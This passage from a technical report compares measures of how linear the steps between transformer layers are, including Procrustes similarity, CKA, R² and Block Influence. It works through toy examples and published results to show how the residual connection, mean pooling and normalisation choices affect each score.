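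*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance between two sets of states limits how differently linear decoders can behave on them, on average across decoding tasks. A particular probe may still behave quite differently on the two layers.

### Rotation across the depth of a model

*An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth* (Bhattacharya and Kolli, 2026) uses the Procrustes fit to split each step between consecutive layers into a rotation and a non-rigid remainder. In six instruction-tuned models, tested on code generation and translation between languages, the size of the rotation was nearly constant across depth, while the remainder varied and peaked at the last step.

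Bhattacharya and Kolli also measured displacement, which is how far the states moved relative to their size. It was typically larger in early and late layers than in the middle third. Within each model it hardly depended on the task, although both the displacement and the remainder were larger at the final layer when the model was writing in a language other than English. They present these results as descriptions of geometry, not as measures of computational effort or causal explanations.

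The remainder includes both unequal stretching, which a linear map can reproduce exactly, and changes that no linear map can explain, so its peak at the last step does not show that this step is the least linear. Telling the two apart would require R² for the same steps. If the fit did not allow rescaling, the remainder would also include growth in the overall size of the states.

The nearly constant rotation also needs careful interpretation, because a rotation's size doesn't determine how much it contributes to the fit. Measures of size, such as the distance between Q and the identity matrix, typically weight every direction equally. But hidden states vary very little in many directions, where the data hardly determine Q. A large rotation in those directions adds almost nothing to ν² − c², which weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it.

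*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides evidence that allowing a rotation can improve the fit. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and analysed the five that trained successfully. A rotation fitted to about 250,000 token states also mapped a separate set of concept directions from one layer to the next with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when the directions were left unchanged. The average rotation was about 29 degrees per layer.

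The step between two layers will probably include some rotation even if no layer's function is to rotate the states. If a linear map A approximates the update, the whole step is roughly the identity plus A. A small symmetric A would stretch the states along perpendicular axes without rotating them, so any rotation comes from A's asymmetry. In Oskin's models, A was almost as asymmetric as a random matrix.

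Oskin's results for longer spans fit the late peak that Bhattacharya and Kolli found. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation captured only 38% of the change, and the states grew by a factor of 1.74, which no rotation can produce. Oskin concludes that these models add the answer to the state instead of turning existing content into it. The 38% is a share of the change between layers, whereas ν² is a share of the later state's variance.

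### Why a Jacobian study found a different pattern

The Jacobian study by Fernando and Guitchounts reports that rotation dominates early layers and that later layers become nearly symmetric. This seems to contradict the constant rotation, but much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "rotation".

Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 input directions that a layer's average derivative amplifies most and measured their overlap with the 64 output directions it maps them to. In the first five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was about 0.04, close to the 0.016 expected by chance, and they call these layers "near-pure rotators". But a true rotation has a condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value) of 1, and the derivatives in these layers had a condition number of about a million.

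Their measurements of the Henrici departure support the same conclusion. This measure is 0 for every rotation and every symmetric matrix, and approaches 1 for matrices far from both. It was 0.91 early in the network and fell to 0.47 later. The early layers therefore send inputs to very different directions and stretch them extremely unequally, and a Procrustes fit would count most of that stretching as remainder.

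The study also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues in every layer come in complex pairs, and presents this as evidence of rotational structure. The evidence is weak, because about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix also come in complex pairs.

With the terms separated, the two studies may agree about the end of the network. A nearly symmetric matrix mainly stretches along perpendicular axes, and in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B the condition number was again between 100,000 and a million. Strong stretching with little turning could produce the large remainder that Bhattacharya and Kolli found at the last step. This agreement hasn't been established, because the two studies used different measures on different text.

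Even with a shared definition of rotation, an average derivative and a fit over data can differ unless the inputs are Gaussian. In the small models Oskin tested, the cosine similarity between the fitted map and the average derivative was only 0.44 even for a single layer's update on real states, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. The similarity would be higher for the full step, because adding the identity to both matrices makes them more alike.

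The two methods also weight directions differently. A fit over data depends mainly on directions in which the tokens vary a lot, whereas a condition number can be enormous because of one direction in which real tokens hardly vary.

Fernando and Guitchounts also passed the last token of each text through an isolated copy of the layer, so that it had no other tokens to attend to.

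## Is CKA a measure of linearity?

R² and Procrustes similarity both fit a map from X to Y and measure its error. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar the tokens are to one another in each layer, without fitting a map, so *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) classes it as a structural method. If CKA is exactly 1, the step is linear on the tokens measured. A score below 1 is a poor guide to linearity, because CKA can be close to 0 for an exactly linear step and 0.99 for a step where a linear map explains only half the variance.

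### From token similarities to CKA

Linear CKA measures the similarity of two tokens by the dot product of their centered states, which is the cosine similarity of those states multiplied by the lengths of both. For n tokens, the n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs in the earlier layer, and YYᵀ contains those in the later layer.

To compare the two matrices, CKA multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. Kornblith and colleagues give a shortcut:

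⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖XᵀY‖²

The left side compares pairs of tokens, while the right side sums the squared entries of XᵀY, each of which relates one feature of the earlier layer to one feature of the later layer. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 features, XXᵀ has 10 billion entries but XᵀY has 16.8 million.

Dividing this number by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows when the states get longer, so CKA divides it by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC with itself. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, leaving

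CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with Frobenius norms throughout. This is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is read as one long list of numbers. It cannot be negative, because the numerator is a square. Statisticians have known the same quantity since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

Take the square again, with a layer that triples the second feature. The token at (1, 1) moves to (1, 3), and its similarities change as follows:

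| Dot product with the token that starts at | Old layer | New layer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), itself | 2 | 10 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −10 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −8 |

Neighbouring corners are at right angles in the old layer, but in the new one the two upper corners point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the products gives 40 for this token. The other three tokens also give 40 each, so the total is 160. The squared entries of XXᵀ add up to 32 and those of YYᵀ to 1,312. CKA is therefore 160/√(32 × 1,312), or about 0.78, while the layer's least-squares score is 1.

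### Three ways to weight the same correlations

To see why the two scores differ, it helps to rewrite them in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions ordered by variance, starting with the one along which the tokens vary most. Let λᵢ be n times the variance of X along its i-th component, and μⱼ the same for the j-th component of Y. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation, over all tokens, between positions along these two components. If every component has some variance, the formulas of Kornblith and colleagues, with X and Y swapped in R² so that Y is the target, become

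CCA = Σ rᵢⱼ² / d

R² = Σ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / Σ μⱼ

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

where the sums in the numerators run over all pairs of components.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the tokens' positions correlate as strongly as possible. The version above averages the squared correlations. It weights every direction equally, so a component with a millionth of the variance matters as much as the largest one. R² weights each component of Y by its variance. CKA uses the variances of both layers, so a pair of components has a large effect only if both have large variance.

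On the square, each old component correlates perfectly with one new component and not at all with the other, so CCA and R² are both 1. CKA also depends on the variances, which are in the ratio 1:1 before the step and 1:9 after it. When a layer only stretches its states along their principal components, CKA is the cosine similarity between the two lists of variances, so it is 1 only if all the variances grow by the same factor.

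Two other scores use intermediate weightings. SVCCA drops the smallest principal components and weights the rest equally. It can, for example, keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, while *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten. PWCCA weights each canonical correlation by how much its direction contributes to one layer's features, measured by the sum of the absolute inner products between the direction and those features. Squaring each correlation and each inner product before summing turns PWCCA into R² with that layer as the target.

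Kornblith and colleagues also show that CCA, R² and CKA belong to one family. CCA defines each direction by a set of weights, one per feature, and a variant called canonical ridge penalises large weights. With no penalty, canonical ridge is ordinary CCA. With suitable normalisation, an extremely strong penalty on Y's weights alone gives R², and one on both layers' weights gives CKA. The penalty favours high-variance directions because small weights are enough to read a strong signal from them.

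*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* relates CKA to linear probes trained on both layers to predict the same random targets, with a penalty on the size of the weights. CKA is the average agreement between the two probes' outputs, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. Penalizing the size of the outputs instead gives CCA. A high CKA suggests that weight-penalized probes will produce similar outputs on average, but it is weaker evidence about a probe for a particular concept, which may depend on directions with little variance.

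### What high and low values imply

If CKA is 1, the two similarity matrices are proportional. Dot products determine every length and angle in the cloud of tokens, so the cloud must have kept its shape. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) note in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that this happens only if Y is a rotated (or reflected) and rescaled copy of X. Procrustes similarity is 1 under the same condition. The step is then linear on those tokens, although other tokens might reveal nonlinearity.

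But a step can be linear and still have a low CKA, because many linear steps change the shape of the cloud. If a layer receives 4,096 uncorrelated features of equal variance, keeps one and sets the rest to zero, R² is 1 because the layer is linear, but CKA is only 1/64, or about 0.016.

Mild stretching lowers CKA only slightly. Stretching one feature of the square by 10%, for example, lowers it from 1 to 0.996. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected training data, includes a lemma that bounds the drop in CKA when a transformation stretches different directions by slightly different amounts.

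Kornblith and colleagues wanted their score to respond to unequal stretching. They argued that the relative variance of different directions carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. They tested several scores by using each to match the layers of one network to the corresponding layers of another with the same architecture. Across ten small image classifiers, the matches were correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with R² and 10.6% with the CCA score above. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers across networks, but matching layers doesn't require distinguishing linear steps from nonlinear ones.

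CKA can even be higher for a nonlinear layer than for a linear one. Suppose a layer maps each point (x₁, x₂) of the square to (x₁, x₂ + x₁x₂/2). Its CKA is 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the linear layer that triples a feature. But R² is 0.89 for the nonlinear layer and 1 for the linear one.

CKA can also be high when the linear fit is poor. Suppose the old states have one component with variance 100 and 100 components with variance 1 each, so the large component holds half of the total variance. A layer keeps the large component and replaces the others with content of equal variance that is unrelated to the old state. R² and the Procrustes similarity ν are then both 0.5. CKA is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99, because it squares the variances, so the large component contributes 10,000 to the sum and each small one contributes 1. CKA therefore has no fixed place in the ordering c² ≤ ν² ≤ R², and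 can be far above or far below R².

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* derives the same effect for a single component and confirms it on five sets of monkey brain recordings. Replacing a component with noise of equal variance lowers ν in proportion to the component's variance, but lowers CKA in proportion to the square of that variance. In the GPT-2 model where 8 of 768 directions held 95% of the variance, CKA would depend almost entirely on those 8 directions.

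Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a representation can be removed before CKA changes detectably. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance crossed its own threshold at about 85% deleted, when the probe was still at 70%. Deleting components is a linear map, so the high CKA was not misleading about linearity, but it did not reveal the loss of most of what the probe had used.

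CKA can also fall when a layer adds new content, even if the old state is intact. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows this by adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations. R² for predicting Y from X would also fall. But if the new content occupies separate directions, a linear map can still recover X from Y perfectly, with an R² of 1. CKA is symmetric in X and Y, so it doesn't show this difference.

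Since CKA ignores rotation and cosine similarity does not, comparing the two might show how much layers rotate their states. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, tried this on DeiT-S, a transformer that classifies images. They compared each layer with the final layer, using centered states, and found that average cosine similarity followed CKA closely. They concluded that layers rotate their states little or not at all.

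This inference is weaker than it seems because the two scores are on different scales. If a layer adds unrelated content equally in all directions and rotates nothing, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a CKA of 0.81. Even equal values would not rule out rotation, and curves with similar shapes are weaker evidence against it. Fitting a rotation directly is a better test, and Oskin found rotation in small language models that way.

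### What an RBF kernel changes

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to two states, and the linear kernel is the dot product. Another common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The RBF similarity of two states is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how fast it falls. States σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and states 3σ apart have 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues set σ in each layer to a fraction of the median distance between that layer's states, so rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect the score. The RBF similarities replace the dot products, and centering now means subtracting the row and column means from the similarity matrix. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

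With a narrow bandwidth, all distant pairs have a similarity close to 0, so the score depends mainly on which tokens are close neighbours. For this reason, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measures local structure with a bandwidth of 0.2. It finds that results with a bandwidth of 0.4 correlate strongly with those from linear CKA.

RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. For small u, exp(−u) is approximately 1 − u, so the similarity between two states becomes approximately 1 minus a multiple of their squared distance. Centering removes the constant 1 and turns the squared distances into dot products. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, reports a bound on the remaining difference that is proportional to (ρ/σ)², where σ is the bandwidth in units of the median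 distance between states and ρ is the largest distance divided by that median. A few tokens whose states have very large norms can make ρ large, and σ must then be much larger before the two scores agree.

Using an RBF kernel does not make CKA a test for nonlinear relations. If the kernel bandwidth in each layer is set to the same fraction of that layer's median distance, a score of 1 still requires every distance in Y to be the same multiple of the corresponding distance in X. With a narrow kernel, the score can be close to 1 even when no linear map fits well. For example, a layer could permute the positions of many far-apart clusters of tokens while keeping the arrangement within each cluster. Nearby tokens would stay close and distant ones would stay distant, so the kernel similarities would hardly change.

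Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but transformers were an exception. They trained ten translation encoders from different random starting points and tried to match their sublayers (single attention or feed-forward blocks) across models. On states taken after the residual connection, linear CKA matched sublayers correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 98.1% for RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4. Reports of CKA scores therefore need to name the kernel, although *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear kernel as virtually ubiquitous.

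### Adjacent layers in sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues applied linear CKA to sixteen decoder-only models with 6 to 64 layers. They ran 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, through each model. At every layer they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a passage (mean pooling), so each row of X and Y represents one passage. Small samples bias CKA upwards, so they used enough passages to have more rows than features for every model.

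They then computed CKA between every pair of layers and averaged it over all pairs that are k layers apart. Calling this average ρ(k), they combined the averages for a model with L layers into a single number:

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with the sum over k from 1 to L − 1

The result is 1 if all layers have a CKA of 1 with one another, and L if they all have a CKA of 0. Gahtan and colleagues found values from 1.08 in two small Qwen3.5 models to 2.30 in Gemma-3-12B, though the Gemma value falls sharply when they normalise each token vector's length before averaging. They warn that low values do not show that a model uses only one or two layers, since the residual connection alone would keep the value below 2 even if the layers' updates were unrelated.

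The average between adjacent layers, ρ(1), is the part that concerns single steps:

| Models | Average linear CKA between adjacent layers |
|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes from 70M to 1.4B | 0.856 to 0.954 |
| OLMo-2, three sizes from 1B to 13B | 0.972 to 0.988 |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes from 0.8B to 27B | 0.973 to 0.986 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.964 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.973 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.910 |

Most of these CKA values are below the 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported in 2024, but this does not mean the steps are less linear than that study suggested. The 0.99 is an R², although Gahtan and colleagues repeat the study's description of it as a Procrustes similarity. An exactly linear step could easily have a CKA of 0.91 if it stretches some directions more than others.

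An average over layers can also hide an unusual step. Mistral-7B has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, so its average CKA of 0.973 could in principle come from thirty steps at 1 and one at 0.16.

Mean pooling makes a larger difference, because passage averages can behave much more linearly than single tokens. The layer described earlier adds the previous token's old state to each token's state. On a text where neighbouring tokens are uncorrelated, its R² is 0.5 for single tokens. But in a long passage, almost every old state enters the sum of new states twice, so the average new state is almost exactly twice the average old state. R² and CKA are therefore both close to 1 for passage averages. Pooling hides the effect of attention here because attention only moves information between tokens in the same passage.

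If every token goes through the same linear map, the passage averages go through it too, so pooling cannot make a linear step look nonlinear. But pooling discards all differences between tokens in the same passage. A layer could rearrange those differences in a nonlinear way without changing any passage's average, and the pooled CKA would still be 1. The values in the table therefore describe how the model's layers arrange whole passages, and the CKA between the same layers for single tokens could be quite different.

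CKA does not require pooling. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes linear CKA with one row per token position and compares eleven recording sites within every layer. Kornblith and colleagues also used single tokens, 75,804 from 3,000 sentences, for their translation encoders.

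## How much of a high score comes from the residual connection?

The residual connection copies each old state into the new one, so a linear map can reproduce part of Y whatever the attention and feed-forward blocks compute. Similarly, predicting that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's uses no meteorology, yet it explains most of a year's variation in temperature. For the least-squares score, an exact formula gives the amount that the copying contributes.

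### Two targets, one error

The state score measures how well the best linear map of X predicts the new state Y, and the update score measures how well the best linear map predicts the update Y − X. Suppose a matrix B serves as the map for the new state. Subtracting X from both the target and the prediction doesn't change the error:

Y − XB = (Y − X) − X(B − I)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. B therefore makes the same errors on the state as B − I makes on the update. The search covers all matrices, so the best map for the update is the best map for the state minus I, and both leave the same squared error E. The two scores differ only in what they divide E by:

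1 − state score = E / ‖Y‖²

1 − update score = E / ‖Y − X‖²

Combining the two lines gives

1 − state score = (1 − update score) × q, where q = ‖Y − X‖² / ‖Y‖²

The factor q is the total variance of the updates divided by the total variance of the new states. It can reverse the order of two layers:

| | q | Update score | State score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.992 |
| Layer B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

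A linear map explains 90% of the variance in what layer B adds to its input, but only 20% of the variance in what layer A adds. Layer A still has the higher state score because its updates are so small that errors in predicting them barely lower the score.

Even if a linear map can predict nothing about the update, the state score is still 1 − q. This is the R² from using the old state, unchanged, as the prediction of the new one, which *Jump to Conclusions* used as its baseline. The update score is the share of that baseline's error that the best linear map removes.

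A state score of 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing q. It corresponds to an update score of 0.95 if q is 0.2, 0.5 if q is 0.02, and 0 if q is 0.01.

The update score can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a layer replaces the old state with unrelated content of equal variance. The state score is correctly 0. But the update is the new content minus the old state, and a linear map perfectly predicts the old state's contribution, which is half the update's variance, so the update score is 0.5. Here q is 2. Whenever q is above 1, the update score is at least as high as the state score, and part of the update score may reflect the removal of old content.

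### The drop after subtracting the old state

Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted update scores that were well below their near-perfect state scores, though they did not quantify the drop. They also found that the blocks' outputs had small norms compared with the residual stream.

The abstract blames the drop on these short outputs, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If every update of a layer shrank by a factor of ten while X stayed the same, the update score wouldn't change, because R² ignores the scale of the target. Short outputs explain why the state score is high. The gap between the scores is

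state score − update score = (1 − update score) × (1 − q)

so a large gap requires both small updates and updates that a linear map predicts poorly. The drop is therefore evidence of real nonlinearity, or of information arriving from other tokens, that the state score had hidden.

The formula also helps explain a result that Razzhigaev and colleagues found contradictory. To make small models less linear, they trained them with a penalty that pushed the states of adjacent layers towards a cosine similarity of 1. The linearity scores fell at every layer, even though the penalty made adjacent states more similar. According to the paper's conclusion, these were the scores without the residual component. Smaller updates raise the state score if the update score stays the same, but the update score can fall at the same time. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the models compensated with more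 nonlinear processing. A simpler possibility is that the penalty mainly removed the predictable part of each update, leaving a remainder that was less linear but no more complex than before.

### A function with a misleading name

The Python package that Razzhigaev and colleagues released with the paper, llm-microscope, has two functions called *procrustes_similarity* and *procrustes_similarity_centered*. "Centered" almost certainly refers to subtracting the old state from the target rather than subtracting the mean of each feature, because the paper's ordinary score already uses mean-centered states. Mussabayev and Mussabayev, who built their toolkit on this code, use the word in that sense.

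A user can find out which of the two scores an installed version computes by running it on artificial data. If X is a matrix of random numbers with far more rows than columns, and Y is X plus a little unrelated noise, the state score is close to 1 and the update score is close to 0.

Another problem is that the formula Mussabayev and Mussabayev print for their centered score gives exactly the ordinary state score. The formula divides X and Y by their norms, takes the difference as the target, and subtracts the smallest squared error from 1. The two scores are equal because the best maps for the state and for the difference leave the same error, and the formula never divides the difference by its own norm.

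Mussabayev and Mussabayev report highly linear behaviour "in both main and residual streams". If their code follows the printed formula, they have reported one measurement twice. They also take the centered scores as evidence that the blocks contribute little to the residual stream, but an update score doesn't measure the size of that contribution, whereas q does.

Dividing the states by their norms before subtracting distorts the difference, and rescaling the difference later doesn't fix it. For example, a layer that doubles every state would appear to add nothing, because X and Y would be identical after the division. Subtracting the raw states first, then centering and normalising the result, avoids this problem.

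### Why Procrustes similarity and CKA have no such formula

The least-squares argument works because subtracting I from any allowed matrix gives another allowed matrix. But a rotation minus I is usually not a rotation, even after rescaling, so knowing the best rotation for the state doesn't help much in finding the best rotation for the update.

Two layers acting on the four-token square show this. The first adds half of the old state, rotated by 90 degrees. The second adds half of the old state with the sign of the second feature reversed. In both cases q is 0.2. Procrustes similarity and CKA between X and the update are 1 because the update is a shrunken copy of the old state, rotated or reflected.

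| What the layer adds | Update ν² | Update CKA | State ν² | State CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the old state, turned by 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the old state, second feature reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The first layer turns and enlarges the whole square. The second multiplies one feature by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, which changes the square's shape. Since q and the update scores are the same for both layers, no formula could compute the state scores from them. The least-squares scores are all 1 in this example, because both layers are linear.

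Small updates still guarantee a high Procrustes score. Even the most restricted fit can leave the state unchanged, so c² is at least 1 − q. Since c² ≤ ν² ≤ R², the other two scores are also at least 1 − q.

CKA has no such minimum. Suppose the old state has 4,096 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a layer adds unrelated content to just one of them. The added content's variance is 5% of the old total. R² is 0.95, but CKA falls to 0.30, because it squares the variances and one feature now has about 200 times the variance of any other. A high CKA between adjacent layers therefore requires updates that are small and that leave the distribution of variance across features roughly unchanged.

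### Layers that look alike by construction

Gahtan and colleagues worked out an idealised case to see how much similarity the residual connection could produce by itself. In this case, each state is the sum of all the updates so far. The updates are uncorrelated across layers and have the same covariance matrix Σ, so they are equal in size and spread over the same directions.

After i layers, the covariance matrix of the states is iΣ, and after j layers it is jΣ. If i is smaller than j, the two states share the first i updates and nothing else, so the covariance between them is iΣ. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

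CKA = ‖iΣ‖² / (‖iΣ‖ ‖jΣ‖) = i/j

CKA is 0.5 between layers 1 and 2, 0.91 between layers 10 and 11, and 0.97 between layers 31 and 32. Adjacent layers become more alike with depth because each layer adds its update to a larger sum.

The other scores behave the same way. For a step from layer i to layer i + 1, the best linear map leaves the old state unchanged, and c², ν² and R² all equal i/(i + 1). The update score is 0 at every step because a linear map predicts nothing of what the layer adds. Even so, the later steps would look highly linear on every state-based score in this report.

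This idealised case would need about 100 layers to reach a score of 0.99, so it doesn't fully account for the scores Razzhigaev and colleagues found in much shallower models. Those models must have had smaller updates relative to their states, or updates that a linear map could partly predict. Smaller updates alone could be enough to explain the scores. When Gahtan and colleagues simulated 32 layers of unrelated updates, shrinking the updates relative to the state raised the average CKA of adjacent layers from 0.911 to 0.9999.

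The next table compares the idealised case with real models. The third column is the average length of an update divided by the length of the state it produces, and the fourth is the average of i/(i + 1) over all steps in a model of that depth.

| Model | Layers | Update length / state length | Adjacent CKA if updates were unrelated | Measured adjacent CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.856 |
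| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.988 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.973 |

In all six models the measured value is higher than the idealised one, but most of it would be there anyway.

The length ratios can also be used to estimate the state scores that copying alone could produce. The square of a ratio approximates q, so the unchanged old state would explain about 71% of the variance in the 12-layer model and 97% in the 64-layer model. These figures are rough because the ratios are averages over layers and describe the mean state of a whole passage. An exact q has to be computed from each layer's centered states.

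Gahtan and colleagues then asked why real layers are more alike than the idealised ones. Matching the measured sizes of the updates and including the state from before the first layer still left the idealised layers less alike than the real ones in all sixteen models. Matching the measured similarity between updates made them more alike than the real ones. The researchers conclude that the extra similarity comes largely from correlated updates. In the six models above, the average CKA between the updates of adjacent layers ranged from 0.60 to 0.85.

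In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each token's consecutive updates in Pythia-410M and found only weak correlations. This need not conflict with the result from Gahtan and colleagues, because CKA ignores rotation. Two layers could arrange their updates in the same pattern but write them in perpendicular directions, which would give a CKA of 1 and an angle of 90 degrees. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged over passages, which may hide differences between individual tokens.

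### Untrained models and weakened connections

If the similarity between layers comes mainly from the architecture, models with random weights should show it too. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with untrained versions of the same architectures. For each model, they divided effective depth, their summary of the CKA between all pairs of layers, by the number of layers. The trained and untrained values differed by at most 0.018, so Gahtan and colleagues concluded that architecture and initialisation largely determine the scale of the result.

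Dividing by the number of layers makes this agreement look closer than it is. For a 24-layer model, the result is 0.042 if every pair of layers has a CKA of 1 and 0.080 if the updates are unrelated, so a difference of 0.018 covers almost half of the range. The largest difference was in Qwen3.5-2B, whose effective depth was about 1.1 after training and 1.5 with random weights. In Llama-3.1-8B the order was reversed, with about 1.5 after training and 1.1 before. Layers can therefore be highly similar without training, though training can noticeably raise or lower their similarity.

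A more direct test is to weaken the residual connection. Gahtan and colleagues trained 12-layer models to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and multiplied the carried state by a factor γ at both additions in every layer. The average CKA between adjacent layers was 0.96 with the normal connection (γ = 1), 0.95 at γ = 0.75, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.25.

This supports the idea that the connection causes the similarity, but the models at 0.5 and 0.25 never learned more than how often each character occurs, so their layers may have differed partly because training had failed. At 0.75, the length of the updates relative to the states rose from 0.32 to 0.82, while CKA hardly changed. When γ is below 1, the difference between two states includes the part of the old state that the layer removed, but shrinking the old state uniformly does not change CKA.

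### Measures of how far states move

Some papers skip the fitted map and measure the change in each state directly. *ShortGPT* (2024), which removes layers to make models smaller, defines a layer's Block Influence as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a token's state before and after the layer. The value is 0 if no state changes direction and 1 if every state turns by 90 degrees. Relative displacement, which Bhattacharya and Kolli used in their study of depth, also counts changes in length. A simple version divides the length of the update by the length of the old state.

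These measures are often read as signs of linearity, but they measure only movement. Three layers acting on the four-token square show the difference:

| Layer | Block Influence | Relative displacement | State score | Update score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns every state by 90° | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles every state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 0.1 × x₁x₂ to the second feature | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.995 | 0 |

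The third layer barely moves the states, and everything it adds is nonlinear. The first moves them a long way and is exactly linear.

Block Influence is nevertheless closely related to the least-squares formula. If a state keeps its length, the squared length of its update divided by the squared length of the state equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the states before and after the update. Twice the Block Influence therefore estimates q, provided the states are centered and similar in length. It estimates how large the updates are, but not how well a linear map predicts them.

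The residual connection's effect on scores matters when comparing models of different depth. Liu and colleagues found that most middle layers of Pythia-410M turn the states by similar small angles, which they represent by 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees. If a state turns by that angle and keeps its length, the squared length of the update is about 20% of the state's. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/depth. Halving a small angle divides the squared length of the update by about four, so a model with twice as many layers should get higher per-step scores on the states even if a linear map predicts its updates no better.

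The first and last layers turned the states by nearly 90 degrees, so a state score close to 1 for either layer could hardly come from copying. It would be much stronger evidence of linearity than the same score in the middle of the model.

A layer that changes the states only slightly can still be important, because later layers may depend on that small change. *ShortGPT* did find that removing layers with a higher Block Influence tended to do more damage. But *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer can change the direction of the states very little and still affect the output. It also reports that cosine similarity gave a wrong estimate of a layer's relevance in 93.8% of the cases tested.

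In practice, CKA between adjacent layers may also mainly measure how far a layer moves the hidden state. Across the models that Gahtan and colleagues evaluated, the correlation between mean Block Influence and 1 minus the average adjacent CKA was above 0.97. This correlation uses averages for whole models, so the two measures could still rank the layers within a model differently.

In the idealised case with unrelated updates, 1 minus CKA is 1/(i + 1) at the step from layer i to layer i + 1, and Block Influence is about half of that if the states have similar lengths. The two measures would therefore rise and fall together even if a model's updates were completely unpredictable from the old states.

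## How do centering, normalisation and outlier tokens change the scores?

Researchers usually subtract averages, rescale features or tokens, or leave some tokens out before scoring hidden states. These choices can move a score from nearly 1 to 0 for the same layer and text. The table lists seven common steps, each applied to both X and Y.

| Step | R² | Procrustes similarity ν | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
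| Multiplying a whole matrix by one number | No change | No change | No change |
| Mean-centering | Same as fitting a constant term | Same as allowing a shift | Removes the effect of the shared mean |
| Dividing each feature by its standard deviation | Each feature's R² stays the same, but all features count equally | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Whitening | Becomes the mean squared canonical correlation | Becomes the mean canonical correlation | Becomes the mean squared canonical correlation |
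| Dividing each token by its length | Can fall below 1 for a linear step | Stays at 1 for a rotation of the raw states | Stays at 1 for a rotation of the raw states |
| Removing each layer's top principal components | Can fall from 1 to 0 | Can fall from 1 to 0 | Can fall from 1 to 0 |
| Dropping the first token | An exact fit stays exact, but other scores can change greatly | As for R² | As for R² |

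### Centering and the shared mean

Centering both matrices has the same effect as letting the map add a constant vector. Suppose a researcher fits y = xB + b to the raw states, whose means are x̄ and ȳ. For any matrix B, the best constant is the one that makes the average error zero:

b = ȳ − x̄B

With this constant, the error for a token is

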